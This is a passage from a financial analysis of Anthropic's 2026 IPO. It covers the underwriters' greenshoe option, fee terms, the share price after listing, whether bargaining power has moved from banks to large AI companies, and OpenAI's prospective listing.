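3. They had 30 days in which they could buy those shares from Anthropic at $83. They could also buy them from anyone willing to sell on Nasdaq, at whatever the market price was.

Which source is cheaper depends on whether the shares trade above or below the offer price. The table below shows both cases, using Anthropic's first-day closing price for the first and an invented price for the second.

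| | Shares at $97.17 | Shares at $78 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks have received from investors for the extra shares | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Cost of buying 147 million shares in the market | $14.3 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Result if the banks buy in the market | $2.1 billion loss | $735 million gain |
| Result if the banks buy from Anthropic at $83 | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| Cheaper source | Anthropic | The market |
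| Anthropic receives | $12.2 billion | Nothing |

If the price is above $83, the banks use the option and Anthropic issues 147 million new shares, which makes the offering 15% larger. If the price is below $83, the banks buy shares in the market instead, which helps support the price, and Anthropic issues no extra shares. Such purchases are the main way underwriters stabilise newly listed shares in the United States.

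The support is limited because the banks have no further reason to buy once they have bought 147 million shares and covered their short position. The $735 million gain is an overestimate, because buying that many shares would push the price up. Banks can also support a price by openly bidding for shares, but SEC rules don't let them bid above the offer price.

A bank with a greenshoe, the option to sell extra shares, can't lose money on those shares and profits if they fall below the offer price. Facebook's banks reportedly made about $100 million this way when its shares fell after listing in 2012. It seems perverse for banks to profit from a fall just after advising on the price, but they would be foolish to hope for one because it also annoys the fund managers who bought the shares and makes lawsuits more likely.

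Banks sometimes sell more shares than the option covers. They then have to buy the excess at the market price, however high, which is riskier for them but means they still have shares to buy even after they have used the option. It is not known whether Anthropic's banks did this.

One of the lead banks runs all this for the others. Morgan Stanley did so for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). The Financial Times had expected the two lead banks to swap the roles they had at SpaceX, but they seem to have kept them.

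### Nothing on the extra shares

In an ordinary offering, the banks earn the same discount on the greenshoe shares as on the rest. Anthropic's prospectus gave them no discount on the greenshoe shares, so they paid the company the full $83 per share. SpaceX had also ruled out any discount or commission on its own greenshoe shares in its amended registration statement. Ritter told Tully that this was unusual.

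If Anthropic's banks had been paid 56 cents a share on the extra shares, they would have earned about $82 million more, including about $17 million each for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. SpaceX's banks missed out on $75 million. Counting the extra shares lowers the overall fee rate from 0.68% to 0.59% at Anthropic and from 0.67% to 0.58% at SpaceX.

The extra shares carried no fee, so Anthropic's total fees stayed about $200,000 below the $550.2 million that Visa's banks earned in 2008. Chittum was wrong to suggest that using the option could lift them above Visa's total. Visa's figure includes roughly $50 million that its banks earned on the extra shares in its offering.

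If Anthropic did negotiate a round sum, the free greenshoe is less of a concession than it sounds. A company that offers $550 million for the whole job could describe the fee as 0.68% with the extra shares free or as 0.59% on all the shares. The banks earn the same either way if they use the option. If they don't, they earn more under the first version, because they still get the full $550 million for selling fewer shares.

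The offering's size explains the low fee rate better than it explains the refusal to pay banks a fee on the extra shares. Visa's offering was also enormous for its time, yet its banks were paid on the extra shares. Two companies refused to pay in one year, and Ritter doubts that most others could do the same. The refusal is probably better evidence of bargaining power than the low rate, though it was worth only $82 million on an offering of $93.5 billion.

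The missing fee also slightly changes what the banks gain by waiting. With a 56-cent discount, they would have paid Anthropic $82.44 for each extra share, so buying in the market would have been worthwhile only below that price. Without the discount, buying in the market was worthwhile at any price below $83, and the banks could make money on the greenshoe only if the shares fell.

In its first quarterly report after the listing, SpaceX put underwriting commissions and other offering costs at a combined $575 million, according to EconoTimes. That is $75 million more than the banks' known fee, and $75 million is also what they would have earned on the extra shares at 90 cents each. The match is more likely a coincidence than a sign that SpaceX paid them for those shares. The prospectus explicitly said it would not, and lawyers, auditors, filing fees and simultaneous offerings in several countries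 also cost a lot.

### What the banks may have earned elsewhere

Anthropic privately sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares, which carry no votes but turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them. It is not known whether the banks earned anything on this sale. Banks often act as agents in private sales and charge a fee, but large suppliers and customers such as Google and Nvidia had little need for a bank to introduce them to Anthropic.

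Anthropic's closing announcement gave total proceeds of $119.5 billion "before deducting underwriting discounts and commissions". This doesn't establish whether the banks earned a fee on the private sale, because the total combines the public and private sales and the phrase would be accurate if only the public one carried a fee. The $550 million fee relates only to the 980 million shares of the base offering. If the banks had also earned 56 cents on each private share, they would have received another $176 million. If they earned nothing on those shares, their fee comes to 0.46% of all the money Anthropic and its shareholders raised.

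Banks can also profit from an IPO through the clients who receive shares, because a fund that made money on its allocation has reason to send more of its trading to the bank that provided it. Tully expects Anthropic's underwriters to earn large commissions from the funds they favoured. The first-day gain on the public shares was about $16 billion, so extra commissions worth 3.5% of that gain would have equalled the banks' fee.

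The trading business a bank gains from an offering is hard to measure, and some forms of it are illegal. In 2002 Credit Suisse First Boston paid $100 million to settle charges that it had taken a third or more of some clients' IPO profits through inflated commissions. No one has accused Anthropic's banks of anything similar. About a fifth of the shares went to individuals, who don't pay commissions on that scale, and much of the $16 billion had disappeared by the next evening. But a bank can reasonably accept a small underwriting discount if it expects the offering to bring in trading business.

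### Using the option after one day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November and fell to about $97 within half an hour. They closed at $97.17, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%. By the next morning Morgan Stanley had bought all 147 million extra shares, which brought Anthropic about $12.2 billion. Anthropic last edited its announcement of the purchase at 7:41 a.m. in New York, almost two hours before trading resumed.

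The timing matters because the shares then fell. They closed on Friday at $88.91, down 8.5%, in what Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026) described as a wider retreat from AI shares. At one point they were only five cents above the offer price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (2026). Morgan Stanley could still buy shares, but the banks no longer needed to obtain 147 million of them.

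EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that Carsten Hesse of Berenberg, a German bank, called the early exercise "less positive for investors", who were losing a potential source of buying support. In Dina's article, Craig Coben, a former head of equity capital markets at Bank of America, called it "somewhat opportunistic".

The criticism is partly justified. While the option was open, a fall below $83 would have led the banks to buy shares, supporting the price, and Anthropic would have gone without some or all of the $12.2 billion. Once Morgan Stanley used the option, Anthropic was certain of the money, but shareholders lost that support. Someone who bought shares on Thursday afternoon might well have assumed it would last a few weeks.

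The banks also gave up a chance to profit. While they held the option, they could gain without risk if the shares fell below $83. A standard option-pricing formula values that chance at roughly $200 million to $650 million, assuming annual share-price volatility of 60% to 100%, which is plausible for a newly listed AI company. The banks could never have collected that much, because their own purchases would have raised the price. Even so, it seems odd at first that they gave up the chance for no fee.

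But banks very often use the option this early when the shares trade well above the offer price. Alibaba's underwriters did so in 2014, after the shares rose 38% on their first day. SpaceX's shares began trading on a Friday, and the company expected the offering to close the following Monday. Its banks had also used their whole option by the time it announced the closing.

The habit is practical, because investors who bought the extra shares expect to receive them at closing with everyone else. Using the option let the banks deliver all the shares when Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November. Otherwise, they would have needed to borrow 147 million shares or buy them above $97.

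Coben's word also implies that somebody took advantage of the moment, but it isn't clear who, because the banks held the option and Anthropic got the money. The company may have asked Morgan Stanley to act quickly, or Morgan Stanley may have followed its usual routine with the shares 17% above the offer price. Neither could have known on Thursday night how far the shares would fall on Friday, but both knew that the market was nervous, and investors most value a cushion at such times.

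### The share price up to early December

Dina reported that Anthropic's shares were flat on Monday 23 November, although most large technology shares recovered that day. The wider market therefore did not fully explain Anthropic's weakness. On Tuesday the shares fell below $83 for the first time, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). Investors who had bought at the opening price three trading days earlier had lost more than a quarter of their money.

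An unusual supply of shares may have contributed. Employees and early investors normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after the listing, often 180 days. Ritter told Tully that Anthropic was unique in having many shares held by these groups with no lock-up. He thought the extra trading might smooth out swings in the price. The lack of a lock-up also let people who had held Anthropic shares for years sell from the first morning, when the new shareholders were getting nervous.

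By 4 December the shares had recovered to about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At roughly $120, they were also above their opening price.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, low | $83.05 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
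| 24 November | Below $83 |
| 4 December | About $120 |

The recovery makes the dispute over the option look less important than it did in November. If Morgan Stanley had kept the option, the banks would have lost money by buying in the market on 20 November, because the shares stayed above the offer price all day. They could first have bought at a profit on 24 November, and by 4 December they no longer could. They might have bought some shares between those dates and softened the dip. They would almost certainly have taken the rest from Anthropic before the 30-day option expired in mid-December.

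Waiting would have helped SpaceX's shareholders even less, because its shares first fell below the offer price a few days after its banks' option would have expired.

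## Whether power has moved from banks to AI companies

Wang and Vinn concluded from the complaints about SpaceX and Anthropic that there was a new balance of power. They wrote that the rush for AI shares lets a few technology companies run their offerings as they like and leaves banks and investors little choice but to go along with this.

In *SpaceX visar skiftet*, Stenlund (2026) relayed a similar argument that The Economist had made in June. Many of the most valuable technology companies now stay private much longer than before, so they are bigger and in a stronger position when they list. This has weakened the banks as gatekeepers to the stock market, while private credit funds and trading firms compete for their other business.

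Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. Investors wanted the shares so much that the banks' selling added little.
2. A bank that refused the terms would have lost more than a bank that accepted them.
3. The companies therefore won terms that other companies cannot get.
4. Those terms will last, or spread to other offerings.

Power here means being able to get the other side to accept something it would rather refuse. It depends mostly on how well each side could manage without the other.

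### How much the banks' selling was worth

Investors ordered many times more shares than either company was offering, and Wang and Vinn said the shares were easy to market. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, probably with little help from banks.

But the size of an order book depends on the price. At the $2 trillion valuation people were discussing in September, the shares would have cost about $110 each, and far fewer investors might have wanted them. Anthropic sold them at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, which Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, called slightly lower than expected.

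Investors also needed some persuading, which Anthropic's own executives did at the October meeting in San Francisco. Finance chief Krishna Rao and other executives had to calm worries about slowing growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some investors left expecting the company to restrain its valuation target.

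The banks' fee was 56 cents a share, so their work more than paid for itself if it raised the $83 price by even 1%. The price ended $9 above the middle of the original range. It is impossible to say how much of that increase was due to the banks, but it would be surprising if it were less than 56 cents.

More important for bargaining, Anthropic needed banks but did not need any particular one, except perhaps the two leads. Investors had ordered many times more shares than were on offer, so it could have dropped a co-manager on the last day and still sold every share. If all 22 banks had refused its terms together, it would have had to give way. But competitors that agree to reject a client's terms risk breaking competition law, so each bank had to decide alone, knowing that another would gladly take its place.

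### What a bank loses by refusing

A lead bank that refused would have given up $113 million and had a poor year in the rankings. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each underwrote about $16.7 billion of Anthropic's shares, while all the companies that went public in the United States in 2024 raised about $30 billion, by Renaissance Capital's count. A large bank that missed both the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings could have won nearly every other offering in 2026 and still ranked well behind its competitors.

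Banks had been spending money and effort to avoid that. Three of Anthropic's banks had already lent it money, and in September the company was arranging a $15 billion credit line, 卜 reported. Before SpaceX's offering, some banks decorated their headquarters with space themes and held exclusive client events, according to Stenlund. Capelouto (2026), in *SpaceX IPO a boon for banks, ultrarich*, reported that banks and brokerages were also using the offering to strengthen relationships with other customers, while SpaceX was setting aside $22.5 billion of shares for individuals.

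Accepting the terms was a fairly small burden by comparison. A bank had to put up with awkward software, late nights and some reshuffling of staff. It also took on legal risk, but it would have under ordinary terms too.

Fees were much smaller at the bottom of the syndicate, where SpaceX's co-managers earned about $2 million each. That is not much for putting a bank's name on a $75 billion prospectus, and a small bank could have refused without much financial harm. Nearly all of them stayed, perhaps to win later business or because they found the terms less objectionable than the complaints suggest.

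One banker on Anthropic's offering declined to sign the restriction on working for rivals, and nobody has reported that Anthropic punished the banker or the bank. This is modest evidence that banks had some choice. However, a company can tolerate a single banker's refusal much more easily than a bank's, because the bank can send someone else.

The banks could also agree to a term and then not fully comply with it. They reportedly found a way around the limit of four bankers each. If Anthropic could make banks accept the limit but not follow it, it had less power over them than the limit suggests. Perhaps so few banks refused any terms because they could get around them.

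### Terms that others cannot get

Ritter told Wang and Vinn that SpaceX and Anthropic "certainly did have some market power" over their underwriters. The unpaid greenshoe is the best evidence of that.

The other terms are harder to interpret. A term can be rare because other companies lack the bargaining power to get it or because they have never wanted it. A garden furniture maker could probably persuade its banks to read the prospectus on NetRoadshow, with their names across every page, but it has no reason to ask. Limits on the number of bankers working on a deal may be rare for the same reason, since most companies going public want more attention from their banks.

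The restriction on individual bankers is better evidence of power because it burdens banks and many companies would want it. Companies often worry about sharing a bank with a competitor, but exclusivity this broad is rare. The number of bankers who accepted the restriction is unknown, so it shows only that Anthropic felt able to ask for it.

If the companies were so powerful, it is a little odd that each paid its banks more than half a billion dollars. Both paid about the rate one would expect for offerings of their size. They may have cared more about control than about fees. Cutting the fee by a fifth would have saved Anthropic $110 million, about 0.1% of the money it and its shareholders raised, and a company might reasonably prefer to use its goodwill to keep its plans from OpenAI. The banks also might not have worked for much less. Only the people who negotiated the fee know whether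 Anthropic asked for a lower one.

SpaceX and Anthropic each hired more than twenty banks, including almost every large one on Wall Street. This suggests that neither company could do without the industry, but hiring so many banks also made each one easier to replace.

### The $14 billion that went to investors

By the close of the first day, buyers of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's base offering had gained about $13.9 billion, 25 times the banks' fee. Economists call this gain "money left on the table" because the sellers could in principle have charged the closing price.

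The low share price seems at first to suggest that the banks still had more power than Anthropic, since a low price pleases their regular clients. If Anthropic could dictate terms to its banks, it seems strange that it let those clients gain $13.9 billion.

Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter examined why companies tolerate this in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002). They found that companies listing in the United States between 1990 and 1998 left more than $27 billion on the table, about twice the $13 billion they paid in fees. Anthropic's ratio of money left on the table to fees is far higher, mainly because its fee rate was so low. Its 17% first-day rise was close to the average of about 19% that Ritter calculates for American IPOs since 1980.

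Loughran and Ritter's explanation is partly psychological. The largest first-day gains tend to come when strong demand has already pushed the offer price above what the owners expected. The owners learn that they sold too cheaply just as they learn that they are much richer than they thought, so they don't dwell on the low price. The paper's example is James Clark, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape. His stake was worth about $120 million at the price first proposed in 1995 and $544 million at the end of the first day of trading.

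A hypothetical holder of 100 million Anthropic shares would have had a similar experience. The stake would have been worth $7.4 billion at the middle of the price range and $9.7 billion at the first day's close. The low offer price would have cost the holder less than $80 million, because Anthropic sold only a small part of itself and the loss was spread over about 18 billion shares. Owners who still had the $2 trillion valuation in mind may have been less pleased.

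Loughran and Ritter's *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004) offers explanations that involve the banks more directly. Average first-day gains rose from 7% in the 1980s to about 15% in 1990–98 and 65% in 1999–2000, then fell to 12% in 2001–03. They argued that during the boom companies cared less about the price and more about hiring a bank with an influential research analyst. Some banks also gave executives shares in other companies' hot IPOs, which made the executives less inclined to argue over the price. On this account, underpricing is partly a hidden payment to the bank, which collects it later in trading commissions.

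Other theories explain the discount without assuming a powerful bank. Kevin Rock argued in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) that poorly informed investors get few shares in good offerings, because better-informed investors buy those too, and plenty in bad ones. They stay in the market only if offerings are underpriced on average. Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt, in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989), treated the discount as a reward to funds for revealing what they would pay. A company might also choose a low price so that its shareholders are happy when it sells more shares later.

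The record of the largest offerings does not favour one of these theories. (The figures are for the base offerings.)

| Offering | First-day gain | Left on the table | Multiple of the banks' fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2008 | 28% | $5.1 billion | 10 |
| General Motors, 2010 | 4% | $0.6 billion | 5 |
| Facebook, 2012 | 0.6% | $0.1 billion | 0.6 |
| Alibaba, 2014 | 38% | $8.3 billion | 32 |
| SpaceX, 2026 | 20% | $14.7 billion | 29 |
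| Anthropic, 2026 | 17% | $13.9 billion | 25 |

Facebook left almost nothing on the table in its offering and Alibaba left $8.3 billion, although both were famous companies that every bank wanted as a client. SpaceX is the most useful comparison because it fixed its own price. If the banks' influence were the main cause of underpricing, SpaceX's shares should have risen less than Anthropic's, but they rose slightly more.

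The first day is also an arbitrary time to measure. On 24 November, when Anthropic's shares traded below $83, the sellers had done better than the market. By 4 December the same calculation gave about $36 billion left on the table, although nobody's bargaining power had changed that much in ten days.

### Google, Spotify and Slack

Companies have tried to reduce the banks' role before. Google tried in 2004 by selling its shares in an auction. Anyone with an account at a participating broker could bid for as few as five shares, and Google would set one price for all successful bidders. The auction was meant to stop the banks from underpricing the shares and handing them to favoured clients.

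Google still hired a large syndicate, led by Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse First Boston, but paid it only about 2.8%. Merrill Lynch dropped out, reportedly because the work would not be profitable, so a large bank has been willing to leave a famous technology offering. Google had hoped to sell its shares at auction for $108 to $135, but it sold fewer than planned, at $85 each. Bidders at that price didn't get all the shares they bid for, so Google evidently could have charged more. The shares rose 18% on the first day, almost exactly as much as Anthropic's.

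A few American companies followed, including Morningstar in 2005, NetSuite in 2007 and Rackspace in 2008, and then auctions nearly disappeared. In *Share Auctions of Initial Public Offerings* (2015), Ravi Jagannathan, Andrei Jirnyi and Ann Sherman found that more than twenty countries had tried them and almost all had given them up. One problem is that small investors may bid high and count on others to set a sensible price. Another is that a fund has little reason to study a company carefully if it can't expect a larger allocation in return.

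Parts of the idea returned in 2020, when the software company Unity had investors submit prices and quantities online and chose the allocations itself. Airbnb and DoorDash used similar systems. Unity's shares rose 31% on their first day and Airbnb's more than doubled, so greater control did not bring these companies' offering prices close to the market price.

Spotify, the music-streaming company, went further in 2018 by listing without a conventional sale. It issued no new shares, and existing shareholders began selling theirs on the New York Stock Exchange. The listing had no offer price, underwriting discount or lock-up. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, did the same in 2019. Both companies still hired Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Allen & Company as advisers. Spotify paid about $35 million for the advice, and Slack paid about $22 million.

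Direct listings caught on for a while. Palantir and Asana used them in 2020, and Roblox and Coinbase in 2021. All were fairly well known, and none raised money on the day it listed. At the end of 2020 the SEC approved rules that let a company raise money in a direct listing, but companies that need money have almost entirely kept using underwriters. Without an underwriter, nobody builds an order book in advance or guarantees the proceeds.

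Anthropic needed tens of billions of dollars, so a listing like Spotify's was of little use to it. But it did copy Spotify in letting many employees and early investors sell immediately. Terms may usually spread this way in this business, with later companies copying only the parts that suit them.

### An ordinary company raising $500 million

Ritter expects the big Wall Street firms to carry on with "business as usual for all but maybe OpenAI". The fees on other offerings may explain why. By a rough calculation, a medical-software company raising $500 million would probably pay 5% to 6%, or $25 million to $30 million, of which the lead bank might keep $10 million.

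Suppose the company asks for the same restriction on working for rivals that Anthropic set. The bank's best medical-software bankers would have to stay away from the company's competitors for six months. If they would otherwise have led three similar offerings in that time, the bank could lose up to $30 million to earn $10 million. It could use other staff for those deals, as Goldman Sachs can for OpenAI, but few banks have a second team of medical-software specialists. The bank would almost certainly decline, since losing this client would barely affect its place in the rankings.

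Asking the banks to waive their fee on the greenshoe would be a smaller request. The extra shares would be worth $75 million, and the fee on them would be about $4 million. A bank that badly wanted the business might agree, but it could just as easily ask for a higher rate on the main offering.

The company also needs more from its banks than Anthropic did. Most fund managers have never heard of it, and many will meet its executives only if a banker they trust suggests it. After the listing, it will want the banks' analysts to keep writing about it. A limit of four bankers per bank would therefore mostly harm the company.

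Tracked documents are the term most likely to spread, because they cost banks little and a nervous finance chief can easily ask for them. Their spread would be weak evidence that power has moved from banks to AI companies. Ritter's forecast seems right for the terms that lose banks money or clients, at least while most companies going public are of this kind.

### OpenAI's listing as a test

OpenAI is the obvious candidate to ask its banks for the same terms. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that it submitted its draft registration statement in June with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. *A $7 billion horse race* (Tully, 2026) describes the two banks as competing for the top position. OpenAI was more relaxed about leaks than Anthropic, saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC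 paperwork for IPO*).

The expected date of OpenAI's offering has moved several times. In June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI might wait until 2027. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times narrowed this to the first half of the year, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Much of the offering could therefore fall within the six months in which Anthropic restricts its bankers. Nobody has reported what terms OpenAI wants from its own banks.

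Private money gives OpenAI bargaining power that companies lacked a generation ago. In March OpenAI announced $122 billion of private commitments, more than Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November from the public and private sales combined. A company that can raise that much without listing can risk being difficult with underwriters.

That alternative has become less reliable. In September investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, close to what investors had offered in September. About $11 billion of the $20 billion had arrived by early November.

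OpenAI's finances are also weaker than Anthropic's. It reportedly made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business was growing quickly and that its enterprise revenue run rate had doubled in the third quarter.

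OpenAI is not desperate, however. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and The Information reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI can spend all $130 billion, it could wait a couple of years for a better market, though it would have to keep paying its computing bills.

This makes OpenAI a better test than another company whose shares are in heavy demand. If it gets a free greenshoe and restrictions on its bankers despite lukewarm demand, the banks have probably accepted these as normal terms for the largest AI companies. If it has to pay for the extra shares, Anthropic's terms probably had more to do with the demand for its own shares. Precedent will help OpenAI either way, since Goldman Sachs would find it awkward to explain why OpenAI should pay for something that SpaceX and Anthropic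 got free.

OpenAI could also ask its bankers not to work with Anthropic for six months. Banks that wanted to work on Anthropic's next bond or share sale would then have to divide their AI specialists between the two companies. They might resist OpenAI's restriction more firmly than they resisted Anthropic's, because it would remove the flexibility that made Anthropic's tolerable.

### An AI company in a weak market

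In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called Anthropic one of the few companies that could go public in any market. That claim got a mild test in November, when technology shares fell just before the roadshow and Anthropic still sold all the shares it offered.

In a harder hypothetical case, an AI company hopes to sell 500 million shares at $60, for $30 billion, after technology shares have fallen by a third. Investors order only 250 million shares at $60, and the price has to drop to $50 before they want all 500 million. The company can sell all the shares at $50 for $25 billion, sell half of them at $60 for $15 billion, or wait.

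The banks' work would matter much more here than it did in November. They would have to find out whether the reluctant funds would buy at $55, and persuade a few large investors to commit early so that others follow. The company would want more than four bankers from each bank on the job. The greenshoe would also be more valuable, because the shares might well fall below the offer price. The company would have trouble arguing that the banks should get nothing for it.

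A bank would also have a better reason to refuse. If it underwrote a fifth of the $25 billion offering and buyers backed out after it signed, it could be left holding up to $5 billion of falling shares, a risk that was remote in November.

But the banks would not necessarily become the stronger party. Few other companies would be listing in such a market, so banks would be short of fees and keen to keep the client. Investors would gain most clearly, because their orders decide whether the sale happens and at what price. Similarly, when OpenAI struggled to complete its private round, investors, not underwriters, made it lower its valuation.

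CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies, went through a smaller version of this in March 2025. It had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but demand was weak and it sold 37.5 million at $40. Nvidia ordered $250 million of them. The shares closed their first day at the offering price, then more than tripled within three months. By then, CoreWeave could probably have been much more demanding.
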